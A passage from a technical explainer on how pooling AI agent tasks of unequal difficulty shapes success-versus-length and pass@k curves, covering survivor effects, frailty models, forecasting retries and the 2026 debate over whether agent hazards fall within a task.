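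That conclusion is doubtful. The success rate before a token is an average over every token that could come next, weighted by probability, so a token the model picks with probability q can lower the success rate by at most 1 − q. For a token with a 99% probability, the limit is one percentage point, and a measured drop of more than ten points must be mostly noise, provided the restarts sample tokens in the same way. Even if the true success rate stays at 50%, comparing two sets of 64 restarts produces a false cliff by chance at roughly one token in 300. Sampled-off cliffs can be real, and they were the majority for the Llama model in the before-and-after test.

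A step that an agent never passes wouldn't produce a cliff. Every run has to get through that step, so the success rate is zero from the start and can't drop when the run reaches it. This may explain some of the results for the smallest Llama model, where the success rate in over half of the wrong solutions never rose high enough for a cliff to be possible. Restarting from every token can therefore find chance failures, while a permanent obstacle shows up in the simpler count of where runs stop.

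## Averaging success over tasks of unequal difficulty

To make a published success curve, evaluators usually average the success rates of many tasks of about the same length and plot that average against length. The product rule still holds within each task, but averaging many products can give a curve with a different shape from any of the individual ones.

### The same steps sorted in two ways

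Suppose half the steps an agent meets are easy and succeed 99% of the time, and half are hard and succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is then 94.5%. We can build two different benchmarks from these steps.

In the mixed benchmark, a separate coin toss decides whether each step of each task is easy or hard. A two-step task is equally likely to be easy-easy, easy-hard, hard-easy or hard-hard, so average success on two-step tasks is (0.99² + 2 × 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.90²)/4 = 0.945². Each further step multiplies the average by 0.945, so average success on n-step tasks is exactly 0.945^n.

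In the sorted benchmark, half the tasks contain only easy steps and half contain only hard ones. Average success is (0.99^n + 0.90^n)/2.

| Steps | Mixed benchmark | Sorted benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 56.8% | 62.7% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 47.0% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 18.3% |

At 50 steps, the agent succeeds five times as often on the sorted benchmark as on the mixed one, although both contain equal numbers of easy and hard steps. The mixed benchmark's curve is exponential, so unequal step difficulty alone doesn't make a pooled curve depart from an exponential. The departure occurs when steps within the same task tend to be similarly difficult. An unfamiliar programming language could have this effect, because it makes nearly everything in the task harder.

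The success curve departs less from an exponential when easy and hard steps are only partly sorted into separate tasks. If three quarters of the steps are easy in half the tasks, and one quarter are easy in the other half, average success at 50 steps is 10.5%.

A limiting step that occurs in a fixed share of tasks, whatever their length, lowers average success without changing how fast it declines. Suppose every step succeeds 99% of the time, except that half the tasks at each length also contain one bug that the agent fixes half the time. Average success for tasks of n steps is then about 0.75 × 0.99^n. The bug lowers the whole curve by a quarter, but the curve still falls by 1% with each step. The rate of decline changes only if the difference between tasks grows with their length.

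### Jensen's inequality

The sorted benchmark does better because of Jensen's inequality. For any convex function f, meaning one whose graph bends upwards like a bowl, the average of f(x) is at least f of the average x.

This is because a convex graph never goes below its tangent. For the tangent at the average value m, with slope s, this means f(x) ≥ f(m) + s × (x − m) for every x. The differences x − m average to zero, so averaging both sides shows that the average of f(x) is at least f(m). If the graph has no straight stretches, the two are equal only when x doesn't vary.

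If tasks of n steps have different constant step success rates, their pooled success is higher than the average step success rate raised to the power n, because p^n is a convex function of p when n is two or more. In continuous time, e^(−λt) is a convex function of the hazard λ, so pooled success over tasks with different constant hazards is higher than success at the average hazard.

When the differences in step rate are small, pooled success over n steps exceeds the uniform product by a fraction of roughly n(n − 1)/2 times the variance of the step rates divided by their squared mean. In the sorted benchmark, the rates lie 0.045 either side of 0.945, so the variance divided by the squared mean is 0.00227. At ten steps the formula gives an excess of 10%, which raises 56.8% to 62.6%, compared with the true 62.7%. Because the excess grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, a spread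 in difficulty that barely affects pooled success on short tasks can dominate it on long ones. By 50 steps the approximation is far too low, giving 22% instead of 30.5%.

Within a single task the error goes the other way, because using the average rate for every step overstates the product of unequal rates. The mixed benchmark contains both errors. Each task has a lower success rate than its average step rate would predict, but some tasks happen to draw more easy steps than others, and this variation raises the average success rate across tasks. The two effects cancel exactly, leaving 0.945^n. Whether the uniform product is too high or too low therefore depends on how the hard steps are distributed among the tasks, and can't be determined from the average step rate alone.

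### The survivor effect

We can also explain the sorted curve by following the attempts that haven't yet failed. At the start, half the attempts are on easy tasks. At each step, 99% of the remaining attempts on easy tasks succeed, compared with 90% of those on hard tasks, so the ratio of easy to hard among the remaining attempts grows by a factor of 1.1 every step. After 50 steps, the ratio is 117 to 1.

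| Steps completed | Surviving attempts that are on easy tasks | Chance of failing the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard is the average of the two hazards, 1% and 10%, weighted by the share of surviving attempts on each kind of task. It falls by four fifths over 50 steps because nearly all the attempts on hard tasks fail by then, leaving mostly attempts on easy ones. The hazard within each task is constant, so the agent is no more reliable at step 50 of a given task than at step 1. An evaluator who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes as a task goes on.

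Frank Proschan found this effect in aircraft maintenance records. Taken together, the intervals between failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of jets seemed to show a falling failure rate, as if a system became less likely to fail the longer it had run. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000), Proschan analysed each plane separately and found that its intervals followed an exponential distribution, with a rate that differed from plane to plane. The statistics package documentation for *acfail*, a published copy of the data, lists 213 intervals from Boeing 720 aircraft.

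Proschan explained the pooled pattern with the theorem that mixing distributions whose failure rates never rise produces another such distribution. The theorem shows only that mixing could have produced the pattern. The evidence that it did came from the individual planes. Each had failed repeatedly, so Proschan could examine its failure distribution separately.

Demographers study the same effect in human populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, use the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each person's risk might be falling, or there might be two groups with constant risks, one reformed and one not. In their illustration, 80% of the population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest a hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75.

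*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) gives a formula for how fast the pooled hazard falls. Its slope equals the average slope of the individual hazards minus the variance of the hazards among the survivors. If every individual hazard is constant, the first term is zero and the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance. In the sorted benchmark, that variance is 0.045² at the start, so the pooled hazard should drop by about 0.2 percentage points per step, as it does. The fall slows as the survivors become more alike.

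The same formula implies that a pooled hazard can fall while individual hazards are rising, if the variance exceeds the average rise. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a population where 5% are immune and the other 95% face a hazard of 0.002 times their age. The pooled hazard climbs to about 0.064 around age 44, then drops below 0.01 by age 75, when anyone still at risk faces a hazard of 0.15. Divorce rates also rise and then fall with the length of a marriage, and Vaupel and Yashin point out that this can happen even if no marriage becomes safer after a shaky period.

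The survivor effect also changes which improvements raise a benchmark score most. If a new model halves the failure rate on hard steps, from 10% to 5%, average success on the sorted benchmark rises by 12.5 points at ten steps but by only 3.6 points at 50, where the agent still fails nearly all the hard tasks. Halving the failure rate on easy steps, from 1% to 0.5%, adds 2.3 points at ten steps and 8.7 at 50. Within one task, improving the limiting step offers the largest gain, but in a pooled score for long tasks, most of the gain can come from tasks that were already easy. Vaupel and Yashin describe a similar effect in medicine. If a treatment helps only frail patients, its measured effect shrinks over time, even in a perfectly randomised trial, because fewer and fewer of the surviving patients are frail.

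### A continuous spread of difficulty

Real tasks have many levels of difficulty. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ per minute of human working time, and that λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean m and density (1/m)e^(−λ/m). Higher hazards are then steadily rarer.

To get pooled success at length t, multiply the success rate e^(−λt) by the density and integrate over all values of λ:

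∫ e^(−λt) × (1/m)e^(−λ/m) dλ = (1/m) / (t + 1/m) = 1/(1 + mt)

If we write h for 1/m, pooled success is 1/(1 + t/h), and the odds of success are h/t. This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of h. In this mixture, averaging over tasks that each follow an exponential therefore produces the log-logistic curve, which had seemed to be a competing model.

Among attempts still going at time t, the density of λ is proportional to e^(−λ(t + h)), so the hazards are still exponentially distributed, but the survivor effect has lowered their average to 1/(h + t). With a one-hour horizon, the pooled hazard is 1.7% per minute at the start, half that after one hour, and a fifth of the starting value after four hours.

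The model also predicts how much success rates vary among tasks of the same length. At the 50% horizon, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the AI succeeds more than 90% of the time on one task in ten and less than 10% of the time on another one in ten. At four times the horizon, the pooled success rate of 20% is a poor guide to the chances on any particular task, because the median task has a success rate of only 6%, while about 16% of tasks still have rates above 50%.

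Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. It can't produce steeper curves, because their hazard rises at first. In Zhao's fits to METR's expanded suite, the slopes for ten leading models ranged from 0.61 to 1.01, with nine below 1. Unequal tasks could therefore account for most of these curves, though we can't tell from the curves alone whether hazards within tasks are constant. For slopes below 1, the match can only be approximate, because an exact match requires an infinite average hazard, which no finite set of tasks with non-zero success rates can have.

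### Frailty and the size of the bend

In demography, a person's frailty is the fixed number by which their risk of dying multiplies a standard risk. Someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard risk at every age. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people die first, so the death rate of the survivors rises more slowly than any individual's risk.

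The idea predates the term, and Vaupel and Yashin's *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* traces parts of it to studies of why workers leave their jobs. In 1954, Silcock let leaving rates vary continuously across workers, and a year later Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy divided workers into movers and stayers. Researchers in different fields kept rediscovering the same mathematics.

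Many researchers use the gamma distribution for frailty because its shape can range from a narrow peak to a long tail, it includes the exponential distribution as a special case, and it gives simple formulas. If frailty has mean 1 and variance v, and the standard hazard is a constant c, the pooled hazard at time t is c/(1 + vct). Pooled success is then (1 + vct)^(−1/v), which approaches the plain exponential e^(−ct) as v shrinks to zero.

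This formula shows how much difficulty spread it takes to bend a curve noticeably.

| Variance of frailty | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all tasks alike) | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.8% |
| 1 (exponential) | 0.25 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 18.0% |

A variance of 0.1 means that hazards typically differ from the average by about a third. This barely changes the ratio of the horizons, and an evaluator would need very good data on long tasks to detect the variation. The four- to sixfold gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a variance between 1 and about 2.4, which means that hazards would typically differ from the average by 100% or more. That much variation seems plausible for a suite as varied as METR's, but other causes could produce the same gap.

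### Averaged learning and forgetting curves

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to find equations for learning and forgetting. Under a power law, the share remembered varies as time raised to a fixed negative power, so the proportional rate of loss falls as the memory ages, whereas under an exponential it stays constant. Power laws often fit the experimental data better than exponentials, and researchers built theories of memory and skill on that result. But many of the curves were averages over people or test items, and William Estes had warned in 1956 that an averaged curve may not have the same shape as the individual curves.

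*Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) describes how the dispute developed. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported that individual learners follow exponential curves. In 2001, R. B. Anderson published simulations in which the average of curves with several shapes, including exponentials, tended to be close to a power law.

Murre and Chessa then proved this for some important cases. If individual rates follow a gamma distribution, the average of the exponentials is exactly (1 + bt)^(−a), where a and b describe the distribution. This is the frailty formula in different notation. They also show that no other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve, and that the average remains an exponential only if all the rates are identical. This is consistent with the mixed benchmark, which stays exponential because its tasks draw a new rate at every step instead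 of keeping one throughout.

The effect doesn't require a large sample. In simulations with exponentially distributed rates, a power function fitted the averaged curve better than an exponential did once there were more than a few participants. The exponential still fitted better only when the rates were very similar.

Murre and Chessa also cite a 2004 analysis by Lee of more than 200 forgetting studies, most of them averaged over participants. In it, 1/(1 + t) fit the data best. This is the slope-1 curve again, which reaches 50% at one unit of time. If it came from averaging exponentials, the forgetting rates must have been exponentially distributed, which means that many participants forgot almost nothing. Murre and Chessa find that plausible because laboratory experiments are often short. They also say that their proof doesn't rule out other causes of power laws, so Lee's analysis doesn't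 show how any one person forgets.

Their argument applies to test items as well as people. If a single student learns each foreign word exponentially, but some words faster than others, the average over the words will follow a power law. An AI agent tested on many tasks is in a similar situation.

### The easiest tasks and the far end of the curve

Very different distributions of rates can give nearly the same curve. Murre and Chessa compared exponential, uniform and half-normal distributions. The averaged curves differed visibly only at the start and soon converged on a decline proportional to 1/t. All three distributions include rates down to zero, and at long times the few individuals with the lowest rates account for nearly all of what survives.

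A minimum hazard therefore lowers pooled success substantially on long tasks but only slightly on short ones. Take the slope-1 model with a one-hour horizon, where the average hazard is 1 per hour. Suppose that no task has a hazard below 0.1 per hour, the average stays at 1, and the part above the minimum is exponentially distributed. Pooled success then falls from 50% to 48% at one hour, from 9.1% to 3.7% at ten hours, and from 1% to less than one in a million at 100 hours.

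These two models would be hard to tell apart using data on tasks of up to an hour. Extrapolating a pooled curve to much longer tasks requires a strong assumption about the easiest of those tasks. In the model without a minimum, an attempt that survives 100 hours is typically on a task about a hundred times easier per minute than the average.

### When the mix of tasks changes with length

All these derivations assume that tasks of every length have the same distribution of difficulty, which may not be true of a benchmark. Suppose that 80% of ten-step tasks are of the easy kind, with a 0.99 chance of success at each step, but only 20% of 50-step tasks are. Pooled success is then 79% at ten steps and 12.5% at 50. Those results correspond to constant per-step success rates of 97.7% and 95.9%, so the agent seems to fail faster on longer tasks. The hazard is still constant within every task, but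 the larger share of hard tasks at 50 steps more than cancels the survivor effect.

Long tasks can also be easier per minute than short ones, if they are long mostly because they contain a lot of routine work. The success curve will then flatten more than the spread in difficulty alone would make it.

A pooled curve has no attempt-by-attempt record that would reveal such a change. In the sorted benchmark, the survivors at step 50 are attempts that passed step 49, but a success rate for four-hour tasks comes from different tasks than the rate for one-hour tasks. The mix of tasks probably changes with length in METR's original suite, which, as Ord notes, combines three benchmarks whose tasks take people different amounts of time.

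## Predicting how much repeated attempts will help

If an agent can retry a task, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the failure probabilities multiply, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. At a 50% success rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is a different measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt, such as running software tests.

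Average failure over a whole benchmark can fall much more slowly. Suppose the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k over them gives

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

so after 100 attempts at each problem, 1 problem in 101 is still unsolved. The average success rate of 0.5 would predict 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. The error has the direction that Jensen's inequality requires, but it is far larger than in the earlier examples.

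This is the reverse of the survivor effect, because the problems that remain are the hard ones. The agent solves half the problems on the first attempt, a third of the remaining ones on the second and a quarter of the rest on the third. After 100 failed attempts at a problem, the agent has only a 1 in 102 chance of solving it on the next one.

### Why success rates near zero matter most

In 2024, Brown and colleagues let language models attempt coding and maths problems up to thousands of times and found that the failure rate fell slowly and regularly with more attempts. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, explained this by supposing that failure rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The average failure rate then falls as a power of the number of attempts, and fits to Brown and colleagues' data gave an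 exponent of about 0.35. Levi also obtained similar curves by assuming that attempts at the same problem are correlated. Correlation is unlikely to explain these data, because fresh samples from the same prompt are independent by construction, but it could matter for an agent that remembers its failures.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a more general result. For large k, average failure falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves as p^(b−1). More precisely, if the density is close to C × p^(b−1) for small p, then

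average failure ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function. The converse requires some mild regularity conditions. The theorem is stated for the negative logarithm of average success, which is almost the same as average failure when failure is rare.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation, which substitutes p = z/k into the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), and the density becomes C × (z/k)^(b−1). The powers of k combine to give k^(−b), and the remaining integral of e^(−z) × z^(b−1) is Γ(b). The result holds because k attempts solve nearly every problem with a success rate well above 1/k and very few with a rate well below it. Average failure therefore scales with the share of problems whose success rates are below about 1/k.

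| Exponent b | Density of success rates near zero | Increase in attempts that halves failure | Increase that cuts failure tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shrinks in proportion to p | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | Flat | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Grows as p^(−0.5) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | Grows as p^(−0.65) | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Average failure can follow a power law indefinitely only if success rates extend all the way down to zero. With success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, average failure after 1,000 attempts is 1 in 1,001, but it drops to about 4 in 100 million if the spread starts at 1%. Every real benchmark has a lowest non-zero success rate, so the power law can hold only over some range of k, the number of attempts. Beyond that range, average failure on the solvable problems falls faster than the power law predicts. Impossible problems make the overall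 decline level off, because average failure can never drop below their share of the benchmark.

### The test on Pythia models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of open language models, attempting 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. With more attempts, failure fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average across problems. The exponential fall was expected because the samples were independent. It was more informative that the distribution of success rates across problems had a tail near zero of roughly the shape the theorem requires. Exponents calculated from this distribution agreed closely with exponents fitted to the average curves. Both calculations used the same attempts, so the agreement shows that the explanation is consistent with the data, but not that it can be used to forecast new results. A second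 dataset, from a different field, mostly showed the same pattern.

It isn't clear why benchmarks have this kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If so, we have little reason to expect the same exponent on a new set of tasks.

### Forecasting from a few attempts

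Forecasters usually calculate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts made, fit a straight line on logarithmic scales, and extend the line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success rates first. With n attempts per problem, rates below about 1/n are too low to measure, but the evaluator knows how many problems fall in that range. They choose a distribution that puts the right share of problems in that range, then use it to calculate the average failure rate for any k. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's. It needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

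In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why the straight line predicts poorly. All its points come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and some points are much more precise than others. The slope may also differ between small and large k. On real data, the lines often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' estimator did better but consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Kazdan and colleagues trace this to the way it sorts success rates into bins, which puts too much weight near zero.

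Their alternative works directly with the counts, such as three successes in ten attempts. They assume that success rates follow a beta distribution and choose the parameters α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The predicted average failure after k attempts is then the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1, and the exponent b is α. When α and β are both 1, success rates are evenly spread and the product is 1/(k + 1), as before.

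In a simulation of 64 problems with evenly spread success rates and four attempts per problem, this method predicted pass@1,000 with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 points for Schaeffer and colleagues' estimator. The simulation favours this method because an even spread is itself a beta distribution. But its forecasts were also the closest when Kazdan and colleagues compared them with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem on real coding and maths problems.

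Kazdan and colleagues also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Problems with success rates of 25% and 75% will both almost certainly be solved within 1,000 attempts, so measuring their rates more precisely does little to improve the forecast. The paper's formula for the ideal allocation implies that a forecast of pass@1,000 benefits most from extra attempts at problems with success rates of around 1 in 2,000. On the real data, however, the researchers found it hard to separate the benefit of this allocation from the benefit of the better fit.

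### Sharing attempts among many problems

The exponent b also affects how to spend a fixed budget of attempts on many problems. One policy is to keep trying each problem until it is solved, then move to the next. When success rates are evenly spread, the expected number of attempts per problem is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so eventually a nearly impossible problem uses up the budget. Meir and colleagues show that if b is below 1, the number of problems solved this way grows only as the budget raised to the power b. With b = 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve only about 2.2 times as many problems.

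Meir and colleagues' method, Reset-and-Discard, attempts each unsolved problem once per round. With 100 problems and evenly spread success rates, the first round takes 100 attempts and solves 50 problems. The second takes 50 attempts and solves about 17, and the third takes 33 and solves about 8. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts does better on average if nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. The number solved grows in proportion to the budget when the supply of new problems is unlimited, but in a finite set, growth slows as the easy problems run out.

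On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the method needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than the one-at-a-time policy to solve the same number of problems. An evaluator who already limits the attempts at each problem would probably save less.

The rounds also give an estimate of b. After a few rounds, the ratio of problems unsolved at the start of a round to problems solved during it should rise in a straight line with slope 1/b. With evenly spread success rates, the ratios are 2, 3, 4 and so on, so b = 1. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Meir and colleagues obtained b = 0.34, the same value as from the pass@k curve.

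### Training can change the exponent

An exponent describes one model on one set of problems, and further training can change it. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear model whose exponent grows with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the problems' built-in difficulty. This suggests training until the exponent stops growing, then using the remaining computation for more attempts. Simulations and two small experiments with real data gave similar results, but the theory covers only a simple form of fine-tuning.

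Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts, can have the opposite effect. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on programming problems and compared different policy-gradient weights, which determine how strongly each attempt changes the model. They fitted the formula exp(−a(k + c)^(−b)) to pass@k during training. The exponent b fell with every weighting except those designed to raise pass@k, which put most weight on rare successes at hard problems.

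A likely reason is that common weightings emphasise problems of medium difficulty, which improves first attempts but does less to raise success rates near zero. Concentrating on hard problems makes the updates noisier, because successes are rare. Either way, an exponent measured before such training shouldn't be used to forecast how much retries will help afterwards.

### Making a forecast

Forecasting pass@k starts with running the agent several times on each problem, with the same prompt, limits and grader as in the intended use, and recording how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. If c of n attempts at a problem succeeded and k is at most n, the forecast needs no extrapolation. The estimated chance that k attempts all fail is the number of ways to choose k of the n − c failed attempts, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n attempts. Averaging this chance over the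 problems gives the average failure rate for k attempts.

Predictions for larger k depend on how many problems have success rates near or below 1/k. If a problem has no successes in 100 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At 3%, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it, but at 0.01% they would solve it only about 10% of the time, so making more attempts at these problems before extrapolating helps.

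The next step is to fit a distribution to the counts and use it to calculate the average failure rate at the larger k. Setting aside some attempts and checking whether a fit to the rest predicts their results gives some protection against choosing a poor distribution.

A model can fit the observed counts perfectly and still forecast pass@k wrongly. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally don't determine pass@k beyond k = n, however many problems the benchmark has. For example, they construct a finite set of success rates that gives exactly the same distribution of counts at 64 attempts per problem as rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Yet the average chance that all k attempts fail eventually falls exponentially for the finite set, while it falls as 1/(k + 1) for the evenly spread rates.

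Singh and Singh also calculated the range of possible forecasts for a Llama model on MATH. Based on 16 attempts per problem, the average failure rate after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range would narrow to between 3.1% and 3.2%. These ranges assume enough problems to remove all sampling noise, so a real evaluation would be less certain. Adding problems reduces that noise, but only more attempts per problem can narrow the underlying range.

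A single hard problem can also make a forecast far too optimistic. On 127 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the same Llama model had success rates above 20% on all but one, which it solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. That problem alone keeps the average failure rate after 1,000 attempts at about 0.2%, but the fitted beta distribution predicted 0.001%.

### Problems with no observed success

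Forecasts are especially sensitive to problems that the agent never solved. Suppose the success rates are the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives b = 0.5. If the agent attempts each problem ten times, it will fail every attempt on 27% of them. The table shows what happens if an evaluator uses the observed success rates without adjustment and either counts those problems as impossible or drops them.

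| | Average failure after 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Unsolved problems counted as impossible | 27% | 27% |
| Unsolved problems dropped | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Counting the unsolved problems as impossible hides most of the benefit of retries, because further attempts would solve many of them. Dropping them removes the problems that determine average failure at large k and raises the apparent success rate on a single attempt from 33% to 46%.

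A beta distribution avoids both mistakes but assumes that no problem is impossible. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half the problems have a 30% success rate and the other half are impossible. Pass@k can then never exceed 50%, but a beta distribution fitted to too few attempts predicts a higher value because it gives the impossible problems a small chance of success.

One remedy is to let the distribution include a share of problems with a success rate of exactly zero. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found this particularly informative when many tasks had success rates near zero. But a count of zero successes can't prove that a problem is impossible. In the data that Singh and Singh analysed, a Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 competitive programming problems and never solved 87 of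 them.

If those 87 problems are impossible, average failure after 1,000 attempts is 71.3%. A standard correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to every problem's count, lowers it to 67.8%. The two figures are close because 10,000 attempts are enough to rule out most success rates that would matter at 1,000 attempts. But at a million attempts, average failure would be at least 62% if the problems are impossible and almost zero with the correction, so a forecast that far ahead should give both figures.

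## Judging what a fitted curve says about failure within a task

Forecasts of retries go wrong when several distributions of difficulty fit the same counts. Curves of success against task length have a similar weakness, which led to a dispute in 2026 over whether AI agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. All sides used METR's public data.

### Weibull curves and falling hazards

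Hamilton (2026) doubted Ord's constant hazard in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The paradox is that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because they evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton suggested that agents might need something similar to get through long tasks, and pointed out that hazards in other fields are rarely constant. People's risk of dying, for example, is high in infancy, low for decades and high again in old age.

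Hamilton therefore fitted Weibull curves, which let the hazard change:

success at length t = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard at time t is proportional to t^(κ − 1). If κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is an ordinary exponential. Each time t doubles, the hazard drops by 24% if κ = 0.6 and doubles if κ = 2.

The table gives success rates for three shapes with the same 50% horizon of one hour.

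| Shape κ | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 66% | 50% | 31% | 20% |

The fitted shape was below 1 for every AI model and for METR's human testers. Leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, while the human shape was about 0.37. More capable models failed less overall, but their shapes weren't consistently lower. Hamilton took these results to mean that agents do better the longer they survive, rather than accumulating errors. This seemed to be more true of humans, who rarely failed after the first few minutes. If this interpretation is right, developers should try to train models whose hazard falls faster during a task.

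Hamilton gave several cautions about this. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the log-logistic. The data were limited, especially for weak models that failed almost every task, and errors in the two fitted parameters were correlated. Hamilton also warned that human time and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's data, and so used the term "task time/difficulty". This is the most serious caution, because a pattern across tasks of increasing length and difficulty need not hold within any single task.

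### Ord's change of mind

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 because of Hamilton's analysis. The exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so the Weibull always fits at least as well, and so Ord didn't regard a better fit as decisive. He was convinced because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. If the true hazard were constant and the deviations were only noise, some should have been above 1. Ord concluded that hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on".

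Ord was less certain about individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so he had expected an unusually low, human-like shape. Its fitted shape was instead similar to those of other agents. He called this puzzling and suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy. He also acknowledged that the log-logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull, though he slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance.

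The agreement among models is good evidence against pure noise, even though they all faced the same tasks. But it isn't evidence against the explanation in Ord's 2025 footnote, that averaging over unequal tasks makes a constant hazard look like a falling one. Such averaging would flatten the curve of every model tested on those tasks, so all the shapes would be below 1 even if every hazard were constant.

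### Many hazards behind one curve

In November 2026, Zhao argued that a curve fitted across different tasks cannot show how the hazard changes within any of them. Using the curve that way requires treating short tasks as the beginnings of long ones, but a ten-minute task in METR's suite isn't the first ten minutes of a two-hour one.

Zhao's model separates the two possible causes of a flat curve. Difficulty Z varies between tasks but has the same distribution at every length. The probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−Z(t/s)^k). The within-task shape k determines whether the hazard falls during a task (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). The pooled curve is the average of these probabilities over Z, and the problem is to find which values of k could have produced it.

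The answer for Weibull curves depends on a classical result that Zhao takes from the statistician Philip Hougaard. For any a between 0 and 1, some distribution of Z makes the average of e^(−Zu) equal to e^(−u^a) for every u. If we substitute (t/s)^k for u, the average becomes

e^(−(t/s)^(a × k))

This is a Weibull curve with shape a × k, which is lower than k, the shape within each task. So a pooled shape of 0.6 could come from identical tasks with k = 0.6, from unequal tasks with k = 1 and a = 0.6, or from even more unequal tasks with k = 2 and a = 0.3.

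Suppose each task has a constant hazard of 1/(2N²) per hour, where N is drawn separately for each task from the standard normal distribution. Success pooled across tasks is then e^(−√t), with t in hours, which is a Weibull curve with shape 0.5 even though no task has a falling hazard. Tasks have to differ widely to produce this curve. About 16% have a hazard below 0.25 per hour, and about 18% have one above 10 per hour. METR's two five-minute repository issues, one always solved and the other never, suggest that real tasks can differ by at least this much.

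As before, averaging e^(−zu) over exponentially distributed z gives 1/(1 + u). Replacing u with (t/h)^β turns this into METR's log-logistic curve with slope β, which is therefore an average of Weibull curves with shape β. Each of those can itself be an average of Weibull curves with any higher shape, so the log-logistic curve can be too.

Zhao's first result, already used for pooled curves, is that constant hazards that differ between tasks can produce the whole log-logistic curve if β is at most 1. The second result covers every other within-task shape k, which can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k ≥ β. The same rule holds for a Weibull curve, with κ in place of β.

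| Slope of the log-logistic curve | Within-task hazards that could produce it |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling (k from 0.8 up to 1), constant or rising |
| 1 | Constant or rising |
| 1.2 | Rising only, with k of at least 1.2 |

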